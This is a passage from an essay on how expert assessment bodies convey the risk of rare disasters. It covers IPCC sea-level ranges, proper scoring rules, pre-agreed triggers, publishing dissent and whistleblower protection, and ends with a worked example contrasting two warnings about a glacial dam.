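The 2021 assessment treated such outcomes separately. It used four methods to project the ice sheets, and their results differed so much that an average would have hidden the disagreement. Suppose one method gives an 83% chance that the sea will rise by less than 0.9 metres, and another gives the same chance for 1.6 metres. The assessment would set the top of its range at 1.6 metres. It would set the bottom at the lowest 17th percentile from any method, so that under every method the true figure has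 at least a 66% chance of falling inside the range.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave two ranges for sea-level rise. The main range uses the two methods in which the IPCC had more confidence. For very high emissions, it runs from 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*. A wider "low confidence" range also uses a survey of experts' judgements and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The IPCC couldn't rule out a rise of 5 metres by 2150.

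Kopp and colleagues argue that the severe case has to appear in the figures and tables, because regional bodies and planners copy and simplify those. That fits what happened in 2007, when the caveat about ice flow was in the text and readers quoted the numbers without it. It is not yet clear whether planners will use the new ranges better. Kopp and six of his co-authors also helped draft the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), so they are partly judging their own work.

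The label "low confidence" is also a weakness, because it sounds like "low probability" when it means that the evidence is thin or the experts disagree. An engineer who needs to know what rise has a 1% chance of happening still doesn't have a number.

### Scoring silence as well as alarms

Critics remember false alarms, but someone has to look for misses. Scoring a body's forecasts counts both errors. The usual method for probabilities is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A body that gives an event a 5% probability scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, if the event happens, and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't.

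The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a body believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the number the body reports, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Understating the number to avoid drama therefore makes the expected score worse, and so does exaggerating it.

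For rare dangers, though, the Brier score hardly punishes complacency. Take 100 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, and suppose five happen. The table compares three bodies, and adds the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
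|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% (complacent) | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| 30% (alarmist) | 0.110 | 0.40 |

The complacent body does almost as well as the correct one on the Brier score, but the logarithmic score separates them clearly. Weighting each error by the harm it does separates them even more. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, staying silent about all 100 dangers means 5 misses, or 5 × 99 = 495 units of harm, while warning about all of them means 95 false alarms, or 95 units.

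The Alaskan review is a simpler version of the same idea, since it counts both eruptions without notice and notices without an eruption. But it can't include unrest that the observatory never announced. Scoring also needs many events, so it can't grade a single estimate of catastrophe. A body that chooses its own questions can choose easy ones, so outsiders should probably set them.

### Deciding in advance what would change the decision

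Assessors fear a false alarm most when the evidence is arriving and somebody has to act on it. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand shifts some of the blame from the assessor to the rule, and makes it harder for an industry to keep asking for one more study. The asteroid network's thresholds (1% for a notice and 10% for planning on the ground) worked this way in 2025.

The swine flu programme of 1976 had no agreed condition for stopping. Hansen and Tickner describe two reassuring studies that appeared early on. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys suggested that the disease would be mild. The programme's scientists knew of the British result but carried on. They may have been right to do so, because six volunteers is a tiny sample, but this would be much easier to judge if they had agreed beforehand what evidence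 would make them pause.

A trigger can measure the wrong thing. WHO's 2009 pandemic declaration, which committed some governments to buying vaccine, was based on how far the virus had spread, not how deadly it was. A trigger can also miss a danger that arrives without the usual signs. Japan's criteria for Mount Asama relied on the signs that preceded its past eruptions. In 2019 the volcano had small eruptions without any of those signs, while the alert was still at Level 1.

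Review dates deal with what happens after a body has acted. They are part of the advice that Hansen and Tickner draw from their four regulatory false positives:

1. Be honest about disagreement, and don't suggest a consensus that isn't there.
2. Say what is known, what isn't and how uncertain it all is, and don't narrow the options in advance.
3. Compare the alternatives, including doing nothing, because having other options reduces the harm of a false positive.
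4. Take particular care when introducing anything new on a large scale.
5. Fund research alongside measures that reduce the risk, not in place of them.
6. Prefer measures that can lead to useful innovation even if the danger proves unreal.
7. Build re-evaluation into the decision, and be prepared to change it.

Most of the seven lessons are sensible, though they rest on only four cases. The fourth applies to precautions as well as to products, since the swine flu vaccine did harm partly because so many people received it. The third and seventh lower the cost of a false alarm the most, and therefore the threshold for acting. The saccharin label lasted 23 years. If a measure costs 10 units a year, a false alarm that lasts that long costs 230 units, while one that a review ends after two years costs 20.

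That benefit depends on the review being genuine. Congress at first blocked the saccharin ban for 18 months to allow more research, but then kept renewing the block and left the warning label in place.

In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, Philippe Grandjean agrees that decisions about hazards should be tentative. He notes that nearly all exposure limits have become stricter over time as evidence emerged of harm at lower doses, and infers that regulators start out too lenient. He may well be right, but a system in which limits are hard to relax would produce the same pattern, as the terrorism colours did.

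### Dissent and protection

Publishing disagreement can counter herding, where experts repeat the accepted view because it is worse for them to be wrong alone than with everyone else. The Bank of England, for example, publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. In 1976 the CDC's advisory committee never really discussed one member's proposal to store the swine flu vaccine, according to the minutes that Hansen and Tickner cite. By some accounts, David Sencer and a few others dismissed the proposal during a break. They had a decent reason, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the main outbreaks began. But President Ford heard unanimous advice, so he never had to weigh that reason against the case for storing the vaccine.

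Advice can be useful even when experts disagree. The Homeland Security Advisory Council heard that the reviewers of the terrorism scale were evenly split on whether to keep the colours, but all agreed that keeping them would require substantial reform. The risk of publishing disagreement is that an industry will quote a lone dissenter for years. To reduce that risk, an assessment body could collect every expert's estimate before discussion begins and publish them all. Readers could then see whether the dissenter's view is held by one expert in twenty or by half of them, and no expert would have a chance to copy the first speaker.

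Legal protection reduces the harm that a false alarm does to the person who raises it. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. However, it covers only breaches of EU law, and many dangerous products are legal when the first warnings come, as leaded petrol was. California's 2025 law on advanced AI goes further in one respect by protecting some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. Neither law would have helped Yandell Henderson or Clair Patterson, who lost contracts, not jobs. Carl Cranor's proposal to protect scientists more widely would have to cover research funding to help people like them.

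Legal protection is also weak by itself. In the earlier example, an assessor who loses 10 points for a false alarm and an average of 1 for a miss warns only when the probability of the event is above 91%. If the law cuts the loss for a false alarm to 2 points, the threshold is still 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. If scoring instead makes the assessor lose the full 10 points for every miss, the threshold is 50%. Using both lowers it to 2/(2 + 10), or 17%.

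### One danger, written two ways

Suppose a panel is watching a lake above a town, held back by a natural dam of glacial rubble. It puts the chance of a sudden collapse this summer at 5%. The members disagree about the figure, so they settle on a sentence that all of them can accept:

> The panel expects the dam to remain stable this summer, with minor seepage.

They could instead have written:

> This notice is level 2 of 4. The dam will probably hold this summer, but the panel puts the chance of a sudden collapse at 5%. Members' estimates range from 1% to 15%. The council should close the riverside campsite and install sirens now. If seepage doubles within a day, it should evacuate the lower town. The notice expires on 30 September unless the panel renews it.

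Suppose a collapse without warning does 100 units of harm. The sirens and the closed campsite cost 1 unit. Together with the trigger, they would avert 60 units of that harm on average, allowing for the chance that the dam gives way without extra seepage. If the dam is sound, heavy rain still has a 10% chance of setting off the trigger and causing a needless evacuation, which costs 5 units.

| | Dam collapses | Dam holds |
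|---|---|---|
| **Consensus sentence** | 100 units of harm. The panel has reassured the town in writing, and survivors know who signed. | No cost. Nobody learns that the panel left out a 5% chance of disaster. |
| **Graded statement** | 41 units of harm and costs. Critics ask why the panel didn't evacuate the town at once. | 1.5 units on average. The campsite's owner blames the panel, which can point to the 5%. |

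The town loses an average of 5 units with the consensus sentence and about 3.5 with the graded statement. But the consensus sentence will look right 95% of the time, and the graded statement will annoy somebody almost every time, so a panel that thinks only of next summer may well prefer the consensus sentence.

The graded statement is better for the town if the chance of collapse is above about 2.5%. The member who puts the chance at 1% could therefore agree that the statement fairly describes the panel's views and still vote against the sirens. With the consensus sentence, the council would not learn that it had a decision to make.
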